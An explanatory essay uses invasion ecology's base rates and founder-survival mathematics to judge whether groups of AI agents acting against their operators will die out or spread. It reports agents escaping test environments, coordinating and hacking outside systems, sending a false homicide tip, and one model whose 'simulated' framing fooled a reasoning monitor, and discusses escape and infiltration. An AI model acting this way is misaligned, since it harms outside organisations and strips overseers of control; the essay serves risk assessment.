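# Why most introduced species die out and a few spread, and how to judge whether a deviant group of AI agents will do the same

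## What an introduced population must get through before it spreads

Invasion ecology is the study of species that people have carried, on purpose or by accident, to regions where they did not live before. Ships carry marine animals in their ballast water, gardeners import plants, and pet birds escape. Ecologists call a group that arrives this way an introduced population. Most introduced populations die out. A few sustain themselves, and some of those spread widely and reach higher densities than the species does in its native region. This last outcome is puzzling because a newcomer faces an unfamiliar climate, unfamiliar food and few possible mates, and so ought to do worse than it did at home.

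Ecologists have proposed several regularities to explain why most introduced species die out and a few spread, and three matter most for judging a small population early. The tens rule is the claim that about one in ten introduced species establishes, meaning that it sustains itself without new arrivals, and that about one in ten of those becomes invasive. Propagule pressure is the number of individuals in each release together with the number of releases, and ecologists expect establishment to become more likely as either number rises. Enemy release is the loss of the predators, parasites, diseases and plant-eaters that lived off the species at home, and ecologists have proposed it as a cause of faster growth in the new place. The evidence for these claims varies in quality. In *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues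 (2012) collected 371 published tests of six hypotheses, including the tens rule and enemy release. They found that enemy release was better supported than the tens rule and that support for the six fell over time.

Since the summer of 2026, the same question has arisen about groups of AI agents that act against their operators' instructions. Some of these groups have been small and short-lived, and people now have to judge whether later ones will be too.

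### Four stages and the barriers within them

Botanists long described invasions as barriers that a plant had to cross, while zoologists described them as stages that an animal population passed through. In 2011, *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions*, by Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, combined the two into a scheme of four stages, each with its own barriers.

The first stage is transport, in which people carry individuals beyond the species' native range. The second is introduction, in which the individuals get out of captivity or cultivation and into the wild. Many species skip captivity because people accidentally release them straight into the new environment. In the third stage, establishment, individuals must survive and reproduce until the population sustains itself. In the last stage, spread, descendants must reach, survive and breed in places away from the point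 of introduction. The further they go, the less those places resemble the one where they started, so Blackburn and colleagues treat spread as repeated establishment under an ever wider range of conditions. A population can fail at any barrier along the way.

The budgerigar, a small Australian parrot, has stopped at several of these points. In Britain, where it is a common cage bird, birds occasionally escape, crossing the barrier of captivity, but do not survive long. On Tresco, one of the Isles of Scilly, a free-flying population survived and bred between 1972 and 1975, but apparently only because people gave it extra food and shelter, so it was not self-sustaining. In Florida the birds increased and spread quite widely, then declined for reasons nobody has identified. Ecologists call this pattern boom and bust, and it can shrink or wipe out even a population that has reached the spread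 stage.

The budgerigar had three different outcomes, so whether it is invasive depends on the population. Blackburn and colleagues categorize a population at a given place and time by the individuals that have got furthest. The categories range from species that nobody has moved, through captive and escaped individuals, to populations that survive and breed at many sites.

Establishment is easy to misjudge because individuals can survive and breed while their population is dying out. The population's fate depends on its long-term growth rate. If λ is the factor by which numbers change in a year, the population after several years is its starting size multiplied by each year's λ. The ordinary average of the λs can therefore hide a decline. If a colony doubles and falls to 40 per cent of its size in alternate years, the average factor is (2 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2, which suggests growth of 20 per cent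 a year. But 100 birds become 200, then 80, then 160, then 64. The correct average is the geometric mean, √(2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.89, a loss of about 11 per cent a year. In the notation of Blackburn and colleagues, the long-term rate r, the logarithm of this factor, is below zero. Botanists and zoologists tend to call a population established only after it has sustained itself over several generations, because a count after one good year can suggest growth in a population that is declining.

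Introduced populations fail to establish for three kinds of reasons. Some concern the species, such as slow reproduction or a narrow diet. Others concern the place, such as resident enemies or the lack of a partner species. The rest concern the particular release, above all how many individuals arrived. Anyone judging a failure needs to know why it happened, because a failure caused by a small release is weak evidence about the next attempt. Starlings failed in New York before a later introduction succeeded. By contrast, Australian authorities repeatedly released the insect *Sibinia fastigiata* to feed on the invasive shrub *Mimosa pigra*, and it failed every time, perhaps because the shrub flowers on a different schedule in Australia than in its native range. If so, larger releases would not have helped much.

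Blackburn and colleagues deliberately leave harm out of the scheme because a species can do damage without establishing. Their example is a single fox that got onto Garden Island, off Western Australia. Jeschke and colleagues likewise call a species invasive when it has established and spread substantially, whether or not it does harm. However, their wording of the tens rule refers to "invasive/pest species", and a pest is by definition a nuisance. Anyone who borrows a success rate from this literature has to check whether the original count was of species that spread or species that do harm.

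### What the stages mean for AI agents

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human intervention. It may browse the web, write code or run other software. Its operator is the company or person that starts it and sets its task. A deviant agent population is a group of agents that pursue aims their operators did not authorise and that can add members, by starting new agents or recruiting ones already running. This definition excludes a lone agent that cheats on a test and a large fleet that does what it was told.

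A member is a running agent that acts on the group's unauthorised aim. A stored copy of a model, like a seed in a packet, is not a member until somebody or something runs it. An agent is not a member just because it runs the same model as one, or because it receives the group's messages while carrying on with its assigned work. When a member's run ends and a fresh instance picks up its notes, that counts as one loss and one addition. Agents that use what the group has found without otherwise joining in will be hard to classify. Observers have to infer an agent's aim from its actions and written reasoning, so the count will often have to be a range.

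Recruitment has no good parallel among birds or plants, which cannot convert other species into their own. Infection is a closer comparison. A group that grows by recruiting depends on how many other agents it can reach and how readily they join, and it may grow quickly without starting any new processes. This is more than a theoretical possibility. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes OpenAI agents in separate test environments that made contact and divided up the work, although their evaluators expected each to work alone.

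An introduction happens when one or more deviant agents begin to run outside the measures the operator uses to watch and stop its agents. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* describes something close to this, a "rogue deployment", in which an AI runs without safety measures, either inside the developer's own data centre or on outside hardware. The new place is therefore a set of conditions, and agents can enter it without leaving the data centre. The ecologists' distinction between captivity and cultivation carries over fairly well. An agent in a sealed test environment is like an animal in quarantine, which is explicitly contained. An agent that a company has put to work with an email account and web access is more like a garden plant, which has suitable conditions and little to contain it.

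The agents that begin together in one such event are the founding group, and those the group later starts or recruits are additions. An agent that turns deviant without any contact from the group is a new introduction. The distinction matters because establishment means persisting without new introductions. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeat the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's description of successive secret AI "civilizations" at OpenAI that began, died out and began again over the summer of 2026. Taken at face value, this was a series of introductions without establishment. If the later groups had instead grown from something the earlier ones left behind, such as notes or hidden processes, it would have been one population that went through severe crashes.

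A group of agents has established once its own additions keep up with its losses through several rounds of replacement. Calendar time is a poor guide to this. Birds take about a year to produce a new generation, but an agent's run may last a few hours, so a group of agents could pass through ten generations in a weekend. As on Tresco, a group that depends on its operator's supply has not established, however quickly it adds members, if its computing power will stop when a test ends or a budget runs out. The comparison with Tresco no longer holds if the operator cannot find the group, or cannot cut it off without shutting down systems the operator needs, because the operator can then no longer withdraw the supply.

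Spread begins when members of the group run on systems that other people administer or that different controls protect, and it is complete when they also add members there. Blackburn and colleagues likewise distinguish populations whose individuals only survive at a distance from the point of introduction from those that also breed there. An agent that sends commands from its original machine to a distant server has not spread to that server, because it does not run there.

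### Which kinds of rogue activity have happened

News reports use "rogue AI" for events at quite different stages. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. He thinks the first two have already happened and the last two are still hypothetical, but perhaps near.

Breaking in is unauthorised access to somebody's system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do this every day, causing trillions of dollars of damage a year, which Sourbut regards as largely manageable. Like the fox on Garden Island, it requires no introduced population. Breaking out is escaping the environment that an agent's operator built to hold it, which corresponds to crossing the barrier of captivity. An agent may do either without the other. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI agents did both in July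 2026, escaping a secure test environment and hacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and tools. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models tried to trick real people into putting malware into an open-source project. That conduct is alarming, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether a population could sustain itself.

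Full escape would put agents on machines the developer cannot reach. Infiltration would leave them inside an organisation, working against it. Either could lead to establishment, but neither would guarantee it. An escaped agent still needs computing power, and without it would not last, like an escaped budgerigar in a British winter.

Sourbut's line between what has happened and what has not is open to dispute. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November 2026 that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had come back and taken over part of OpenAI, and that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure to them. If so, something near infiltration has already taken place. But this was a spoken remark, not a technical finding, and it leaves open whether the agents held on to that infrastructure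 or replaced their losses while they had it. The term "loss of control" does not settle this either, because a United Nations scientific panel on AI, as the same article reports, uses it for cases where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. One unstoppable agent would meet that test, and so might a group that was about to die out on its own.

### The questions a judge has to answer

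Someone who learns of a small deviant group has to decide what to do before it is clear whether the group will die out or spread. Five questions help, and they are best asked in this order because the early ones require the least knowledge of the case.

1. How often do introductions of this kind succeed? The answer requires a count of failures as well as successes, and Blackburn and colleagues add that the comparison must stay within a stage. To learn why some groups establish after breaking out, one compares them with groups that broke out and died, and leaves aside the far larger number of agents that never got out at all.

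2. How large is the founding group, and how many such groups have there been? A rate for introductions in general may be badly wrong for an unusually large one, or for the tenth in a month.

3. Is there a critical size, a number below which the group shrinks and above which it grows? Some species have one, because their members survive or breed less well when they are few. If agents depend on each other in a similar way, a modest difference in the starting number could decide the outcome.

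4. What held numbers down before? For a species this means its enemies at home. For agents it means monitoring, limits on computing power, the end of a run and an operator who switches things off, and the judge has to find out which of these the group has left behind and which still reach it.

5. Can anything still be done? Blackburn and colleagues match prevention, containment, eradication and mitigation to different stages of an invasion, so the answer depends on how far the group has already got.

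## Choosing a base rate for success

The base rate of establishment is the share of introductions that succeed in some class of comparable cases. It gives a first estimate before anyone knows much about the group, and later facts shift that estimate. Ecologists have published rates of both one in ten and one in two, and a judge will react quite differently depending on which rate they start from.

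### Where "one in ten" came from

The British biologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter gave the tens rule its best-known form in 1996, working largely from records of species in Britain. Williamson had published an earlier version with a different co-author in 1986. The full rule includes a step before establishment and spread, in which only about one in ten of the species that people bring to a region gets into the wild. Over all three steps, the rule gives one invasive species or pest for every thousand species imported, or one for every hundred that reach the wild.

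"One in ten" was always approximate. Williamson suggested that any rate between 5 and 20 per cent should count as agreeing with the rule. If the last two steps each have a rate in that range, between 0.25 per cent (5 per cent of 5 per cent) and 4 per cent (20 per cent of 20 per cent) of the species that reach the wild would pass both, a sixteenfold difference.

Even so, most data fall outside Williamson's range of 5 to 20 per cent. Jeschke and colleagues used the range to score 74 published tests of the tens rule, 50 of which concerned the step from release to establishment. They counted a rate within the range as support, a rate above 25 per cent as evidence against the rule, and any other rate as undecided. By this fairly lenient standard, 28 per cent of the tests supported the rule. It did better for plants and invertebrates than for vertebrates, but it passed no more than half of its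 tests in any group of species or type of habitat.

### What later counts found

Vertebrates depart furthest from the tens rule. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) covers all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. It records which of them people had introduced to the other continent, which of those had established, and which had then spread. About half succeeded at each of the last two steps, so roughly a quarter of the introduced species spread, where the tens rule predicts one in a hundred. The direction of introduction made no clear difference, which counts against the old idea that Eurasian species are exceptionally good invaders. The figure for spread could be somewhat low, because introductions from North America to Europe were still increasing at the time of the study and some recent arrivals may not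 have had time to spread.

A worldwide count gave similar or higher rates. *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke 2008) found that 79 per cent of introduced mammals established and 63 per cent of those became invasive. The figures for birds were 50 and 34 per cent. Overall, about 50 per cent of introduced mammals and 17 per cent of introduced birds became invasive. Jeschke had no worldwide data on propagule pressure, so the study cannot show whether mammals are better colonists or people released more of them.

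Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues (2012), in *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders*, collected records of individual introductions, including failures. They report average success rates of 67 per cent for amphibians and 62 per cent for reptiles. Pooling their records gives lower rates, 56 per cent for amphibians (206 of 371 introductions) and 47 per cent for reptiles (560 of 1,201). The reported averages are probably higher because they were calculated by averaging the rates for each species or place. For example, if one species establishes in its only release and another establishes in three of nine, the average of the two species' rates is 67 per cent, but only four of the ten releases succeeded.

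Plants come closer to the rule, though most places still exceed it. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, point out that the original analysis rested on small groups of plants in Great Britain and Australia. They compiled a worldwide database of 9,501 established plants and 2,924 invasive ones, counting a plant as invasive if it had negative impacts. The invasion rate is 24 per cent if the two groups are separate, making 12,425 species in all, and 31 per cent if the 9,501 include the invasive plants. The 24 per cent figure is very probably right, because NE CASC's *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), a summary from the climate research centre where Pfadenhauer and Bradley work, gives the total as more than 12,000 species.

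A single worldwide rate is of little use for a particular place, however. Among regions with at least 2,000 recorded non-native plants, Pfadenhauer and Bradley found rates from 7.2 to 33.8 per cent, with higher rates on islands and in the tropics. The rate also depends on the size of the area, averaging 17 per cent for countries and 25 per cent for continents. This may be partly because of how harmful plants are counted. If two countries have the same 100 established plants, and 17 do harm in each country but only nine do harm in both, then 25 of the 100 do harm somewhere in the combined area. In the north-eastern United States and neighbouring Canadian provinces the average is 11.1 per cent, and NE CASC advises managers there to keep using the tens rule.

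Jeschke and Pyšek (2018), in *Tens rule*, analysed 102 tests from 65 publications and found no support for the tens rule. They propose replacing it with a rate of about 50 per cent per step for vertebrates and 25 per cent for other organisms, particularly plants and invertebrates. These are better defaults than 10 per cent, but they come from the same kinds of records, which can mislead.

### How a base rate goes wrong

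Failed introductions often go unrecorded, which makes success look more common than it is. Thousands of plant-eating insects arrive in the United States every year, and most of those that die out are never recorded. If a researcher finds records of 100 releases, half of them successful, the success rate looks like 50 per cent. If another 300 releases failed without being recorded, the true rate is 12.5 per cent. Ferreira and colleagues found a hint of this bias, because establishment was less common in Europe and North America, where they presumed the data to be good, than in the world as a whole. Cooler climates could also explain the difference, since many reptiles and amphibians need warmth. But missing failures remain the best defence of the tens rule, because they would inflate the later, higher counts.

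Counting species when the question is about releases also pushes the rate up. A species that people released ten times and that established once counts as a success, although nine of the ten releases failed. If each release has a 10 per cent chance and the releases are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Similarly, a species-level rate of 50 per cent could come from ten releases per species with a chance of less than 7 per cent each. Someone who has just learned of a single release needs the rate per release, but the 50 per cent that Jeschke and Strayer found is the rate per species. The gap between the two rates depends on how often people released each species, which is one of the two components of propagule pressure and is often unknown.

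Researchers also define "invasive" differently. Jeschke and Strayer use it for species that have established and spread. Jeschke (2008) does not include harm in his definition, since he notes that many invasive species cause damage, which implies that some do not. Pfadenhauer and Bradley require negative impacts. Some of the gap between their 24 per cent for plants and Jeschke and Strayer's 50 per cent for vertebrates may therefore come from the definitions and not from the organisms. Jeschke and Pyšek deal with this by splitting the tens rule into two versions, one about completing the steps of an invasion and the other about causing significant harm.

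Finally, people choose many of the species they move because they expect them to do well. Specialists who release insects to control a weed or a pest look for species that suit the climate and the target. Williamson and Fitter reported that about 33 per cent of these insects established, compared with an estimated 10 per cent of introduced insects in general. Vertebrates probably show the same effect, because people moved only about 5 per cent of the native species between Europe and North America, and favoured game animals, familiar birds and fish worth catching. A success rate taken from chosen species will be too high for accidental arrivals, but it may be about right for a newcomer that somebody has selected, on purpose or not, for the ability to cope.

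For these reasons, 50 per cent is an upper limit more than a best guess for the chance that one accidental release of an unfamiliar vertebrate will succeed. The most useful comparison is a set of releases of similar species into similar places that someone tracked whether or not they succeeded. Such sets are uncommon, so anyone making the estimate often has to work with a range.

### Many rare chances

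A low base rate can be reassuring about one introduction and alarming about many. If each introduction succeeds with probability p, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 per cent and there are 500 introductions, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent, and the expected number of successes is five. After 69 introductions, at least one success is already more likely than not. Even if p is only 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 500 introductions is 39 per cent. This is why the high failure rate of introduced species has never protected countries with busy ports, and why Jeschke and Strayer recommend reducing the number of introductions, as do Ferreira and colleagues.

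The formula depends heavily on the newcomers' chances being independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1 per cent chance that all 500 newcomers share an advantage that lets them establish, and that without it none of them can. Each newcomer still has a 1 per cent chance, and the expected number of successes is still five. But the chance of any success is now only 1 per cent, and in that case all 500 succeed. Real cases fall somewhere between full independence and this example. If the repeated failures of *Sibinia fastigiata* in Australia had a common cause, the later ones added little to the evidence from the first few. A species that has failed repeatedly can also succeed later if conditions change, for example if the climate warms or somebody starts putting out food.

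Even when the cases are independent, a record of failures is weaker evidence of a low success rate than it seems. If 20 groups have failed and none has succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, because at that rate 20 failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. After 500 straight failures the corresponding limit is about 0.6 per cent, but at that rate another 500 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Anyone judging the risk therefore needs to know how many attempts are still to come as well as how many have failed.

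### What Anthropic counted

The animal and plant rates don't carry over to AI agents, because they come from organisms with particular biology that people moved for particular reasons. A base rate for agents requires a count of agents out of a known total. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published one such count for its cybersecurity tests.

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of an outside organisation. In all three, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard test in which it has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece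 of data. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2 per 100,000. The three incidents involved six runs, so counting runs instead gives about 4 per 100,000. Four of those runs were of the same exercise and attacked the same company, whose web address matched the name of the exercise's fictional target. These four were not independent chances, since one coincidence of names produced them all. With only three incidents, chance alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 6 per 100,000, even if the review had missed nothing.

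The review relied on a search by AI agents, which overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August, while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that they contained a fourth incident, from January. Adding it to the first three does not give a rate of 4 in 141,006, because it came from outside those runs and Anthropic does not give the size of the overlooked set.

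Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan found 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The rate therefore depends almost entirely on which total is used as the denominator, as the table shows. The last row comes from separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

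| What was counted | Events | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review: 141,006 test runs | 3 incidents | 2 |
| The same runs, counting each run that broke in | 6 runs | 4 |
| Wider search: 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 4 incidents | 0.04 |
| Wider search: all 481 million transcripts | 4 incidents | 0.0008 |
| UK AI Security Institute: 43 runs with internet access switched on | 9 runs | 21,000 |

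The Institute tested one model, Claude Mythos 5, and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is roughly 5,000 times the rate per run in Anthropic's first review. The comparison is imprecise because the two sets of tests used different exercises and the Institute's category of unsanctioned actions may be wider than unauthorised access. Still, a gap that large suggests break-ins were rare in Anthropic's tests mostly because few runs offered the opportunity.

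Anthropic's follow-up experiments support this. Anthropic modelled a simulated exercise on one of the incidents, made it impossible to solve within the permitted scope, and gave it to several models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. Because the exercise was a simulation, these figures may not predict behaviour on the real internet. But they do show that a base rate of 2 per 100,000 would be far too low for someone whose agents face that situation every day.

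As in ecology, the count also leaves out events that nobody noticed. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations in the first report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic also tested whether monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated and the monitor accepted this. Other events are noticed late. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a false homicide tip that another Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which Anthropic discovered ten weeks later, on 28 September.

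The tip is not among the four incidents, because it involved no break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups it with cases that Anthropic considers significantly less severe, including models that ran commands on a server through a software flaw or got around a fee or access restriction to reach data. Someone who counted every unauthorised action on an outside system would get a higher rate than Anthropic's, much as a botanist who counts every spreading plant gets a different rate from one who counts only the harmful ones. The recorded rate also depends on reporting rules. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the Trump administration now requires AI companies to notify affected parties when their models cause security incidents. If this brings more cases to light,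 the recorded rate will rise even if the agents behave no differently.

### Why the count is not a rate of establishment

An establishment rate is the number of groups that established divided by the number introduced. Anthropic's figure divides break-ins by test runs, and neither number counts groups. In almost all the runs, the agent never reached an outside system, and the break-ins were actions by single agents. In each run, one Claude instance worked alone for 10 to 34 hours on its assigned exercise. Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents and no case of a model copying itself out of the test environment. Since no agent tried to add a member, the runs can't be counted as groups that tried to persist and failed.

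It is doubtful that the seven runs count as introductions. The agents affected distant systems, but Anthropic's accounts do not describe any agent running on those systems, and at least one run stopped because its session timed out. The agents were also pursuing the goal they had been assigned. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, saying that the models believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew part of that account. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and METR is investigating independently. But being reckless in pursuit of an assigned goal is different from pursuing an unauthorised one.

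Even if we generously count all seven runs as failed introductions, the results would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 35 per cent. If the four runs against the same company count as one attempt, the limit rises to 53 per cent. We could learn very little about establishment from so few attempts, even if the agents had been trying to establish themselves.

The count is more useful for estimating n, the number of introductions in the formula for many rare chances, because an agent that can reach outside systems has crossed one of the barriers that an escaping group would have to cross. If the conditions of Anthropic's first review held for another million runs, about 43 of them would break into a real system. With internet access switched on, as in the Institute's tests, the number could be thousands of times higher. The count gives no information about p, the chance that each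 introduction succeeds. Estimating p requires looking at tests of whether agents can replicate and keep themselves running, and at the size and circumstances of the particular group.

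## Estimating the chance that a small founding group survives

Knowing how many individuals arrived, and in how many releases, can improve on an estimate based only on the base rate for introductions in general. Simple probability theory predicts how much these two parts of propagule pressure matter, and ecologists have compared the predictions with experiments and historical records.

### Why a growing population can die out

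Suppose that births in an introduced population exceed deaths by 10 per cent. The population grows on average, but if it starts with five birds, a cat and a cold night may kill them all. Ecologists use the term demographic stochasticity for chance variation in which individuals breed and which die. It has a large effect on a population of five birds but hardly any on one of 5,000, because good and bad luck largely cancel out across that many birds.

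Bad years are different because a drought or a hard winter lowers every member's chances at once. A larger group still takes longer to die out, but some members' good luck no longer makes up for others' bad luck. A local disaster such as a fire is the extreme case, since it can kill 500 birds as easily as five.

Choosing a good place does not remove these risks. Conservationists who reintroduce a rare species pick sites where it ought to thrive, but at most about 30 per cent of their introductions succeed, according to earlier studies summarised in *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations*.

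### The formula for a founding group

The simplest model assumes that each member gives birth at a steady rate b and dies at a steady rate d, whatever the other members do. Let q be the chance that one founder's line, meaning the founder and all its descendants, eventually dies out. The first thing to happen to the founder is a death with probability d/(b + d) or a birth with probability b/(b + d). If it dies first, the line is over. If it gives birth first, there are two individuals, each with a line of its own, and both lines have to die out, which has probability q². Therefore

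q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q².

The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b. When births exceed deaths, q is d/b. Otherwise, q is 1 and the line is certain to die out.

A group of N founders dies out only if all N lines do. If the lines are independent, this has probability q^N, so the chance of establishment is

1 − q^N.

If births exceed deaths by 10 per cent, q is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A single founder then has a 9 per cent chance of establishment, five founders have a 38 per cent chance and 50 have a 99 per cent chance. The table gives the chances for other growth rates.

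| Births compared with deaths | 1 founder | 5 founders | 10 founders | 50 founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% higher | 1% | 5% | 9% | 39% |
| 10% higher | 9% | 38% | 61% | 99% |
| 50% higher | 33% | 87% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Twice as high | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The number of founders matters most when births only slightly outnumber deaths. If births are twice as frequent as deaths, five founders are almost sure to succeed. A population whose births fall short of deaths eventually dies out, however many founders it has. A founder here means an individual that can reproduce by itself, such as a self-fertilising plant or a pregnant rabbit. For most birds the nearest equivalent is a breeding pair.

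*Individual and patch behaviour in structured metapopulation models* (2014) gives the same formula for a more general case, in which founders may leave any number of offspring at any age. The value of q then depends on both the average number of offspring and how they are spread among the parents. Suppose that one member in ten leaves 11 offspring and the rest leave none. The average is 1.1 per member, as it is when births exceed deaths by 10 per cent, but q rises from 0.91 to 0.98. A group of five founders then has a 9 per cent chance of surviving instead of 38 per cent.

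Someone watching a group can also reapply the formula at any time, using the current number of members instead of the number of founders. With births 10 per cent above deaths, a group of five that has grown to 20 has an 85 per cent chance of surviving, and one that has shrunk to two has a 17 per cent chance. At the same rates, about 48 per cent of groups that start with five die out within ten average lifetimes, and only another 14 per cent die out later.

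The model ignores crowding, which slows growth as a place fills up. *Invasion probabilities, hitting times, and some fluctuation theory* (2017) shows that this barely affects the estimate if the place can support many individuals, because a population that grows well beyond a handful almost always becomes much larger. The paper adds that a large rise or sudden fall that looks like recovery or collapse may result from little more than chance in births and deaths.

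### One large release or ten small ones

If the lines are independent, dividing the founders among several releases doesn't change the chance that every line dies out. Ten releases of 10 all fail with probability (q¹⁰)¹⁰ = q¹⁰⁰, the same as one release of 100.

When a disaster can wipe out a whole site, several small releases can have a better chance than one large one. Suppose that every site has a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that kills everything there, and that births exceed deaths by 10 per cent at sites that escape. One release of 100 individuals has about a 50 per cent chance, because it almost always succeeds if its site escapes. A release of 10 has a chance of only 0.5 × 0.61, or 31 per cent, but the chance that at least one of ten such releases succeeds is 1 − 0.69¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. This advantage depends on disasters striking the sites independently. If one drought covers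 all ten sites, the chance that at least one release succeeds falls to about 50 per cent.

An Allee effect, in which individuals survive or breed less well when there are few of them, can reverse the ranking. If groups smaller than 20 always shrink, the ten small releases all fail, while the large one still succeeds half the time.

The effect of repeated releases at the same site is less clear, because later arrivals can rescue or interbreed with earlier ones. Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018), in *Parsing propagule pressure*, tested this with red flour beetles. They put 20 beetles into each new habitat, either all at once or in equal batches over two, four or five generations, and followed the populations for seven generations. More and smaller batches generally gave a better chance of survival, and fluctuations in habitat quality made no difference to survival. They counted any population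 still alive as established, but populations that received new beetles in the fifth generation had had little time to fail, so they also counted survivors three generations after the last batch.

Koontz and colleagues also review evidence in favor of fewer, larger introductions. In an experiment with a small shrimp-like crustacean and in simulations of bird introductions, one large introduction did better than several small ones with the same total. In another set of simulations, many small introductions did best, but a few large ones did best once the researchers added an Allee effect. Someone who knows only the total number of arrivals therefore can't tell whether coming in batches raised or lowered their chance of survival.

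### What the experiments and records show

Memmott, Craze and colleagues (2005) released a psyllid, a small plant-feeding insect, at 55 sites along a 135 km line in New Zealand to control a weed. They made ten releases each of 2, 4, 10, 30 and 90 insects and five releases of 270. Six years later there were psyllids at 22 of the sites. Larger groups were more likely to have established, but the size of the release mattered only in the first year. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since a colony's prospects depend on its present size and the number of founders soon stops mattering.

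Most of the other evidence comes from records of what people happened to release. Colautti, Grigorovich and MacIsaac (2006), in *Propagule pressure*, reviewed studies of what makes a species a good invader and a habitat easy to invade. Only three of 13 species characteristics and two of six habitat characteristics gave consistent results. Propagule pressure was a significant predictor in 55 of 64 cases, yet only about 29 per cent of studies had considered it. That omission casts doubt on other findings, because people do not choose at random which species to release. If gardeners plant a showy shrub a thousand times and a dull one ten times, showy flowers will look like a characteristic of good invaders. Colautti and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers first ask how much of a pattern propagule pressure could produce by itself.

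Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, screened about 3,000 papers and found 56 studies, with 96 estimates, that had measured the effect of propagule pressure on success. On average, success rose with propagule pressure, with a correlation of about 0.44. The effect was weaker for plants, perhaps because many can reproduce without a mate, and weaker in studies that accounted for other variables. They tested for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, and found none.

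Cassey and colleagues combined 11 experiments in which researchers had set the number of founders. A tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of success by about 11, with a plausible range of 7 to 18.5. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a group with a 20 per cent chance at 10 founders would have about 73 per cent at 100. The chance of success rose most steeply between those two sizes. Groups of about 10 usually failed and groups of about 100 usually succeeded, though success was never certain. Cassey and colleagues conclude that releases must be cut to fewer than 10 individuals to make it fairly certain that a species won't establish. However, the experiments used an easier test than establishment, because researchers counted a population as a success if it was still alive after a period they had chosen, which only had to be longer than one generation.

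### Whether success caused the releases

In historical records, unlike in these experiments, a large total of birds released may be a result of success as much as a cause. People may go on releasing a species because it is doing well, and game managers add birds to established populations so that hunters have more to shoot. This could also affect a well-known analysis of 496 introductions of 79 bird species to New Zealand. *Spatial Dynamics of Invasion* reports that repeated introduction was the strongest predictor of establishment in that analysis. Most species that people introduced four times or fewer never established, which could be because four attempts were too few or because people stopped trying with species that were doing badly.

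Moulton and Cropper (2019), in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, support this objection with records of 832 introductions, one of which covers more than four million common pheasants. Introductions of 2 to 10 birds succeeded 28 per cent of the time and those of 11 to 100 succeeded 34 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also found no significant trend when they sorted all 832 into 38 size classes.

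A published reply, *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, re-analyses the same records. Its main criticism is that Moulton and Cropper did not properly allow for the very different numbers of introductions in the 38 classes, which ranged from four to 227. With this corrected, the trend is highly significant, and it gets stronger when the analysis also allows for the kind of bird and the location. On the objection itself, the reply cites earlier work which found that success did not consistently lead people to release more birds, and that larger groups did better even when people had released all the birds at once. Experiments with numbers fixed in advance, like the one with psyllids, cannot have this bias.

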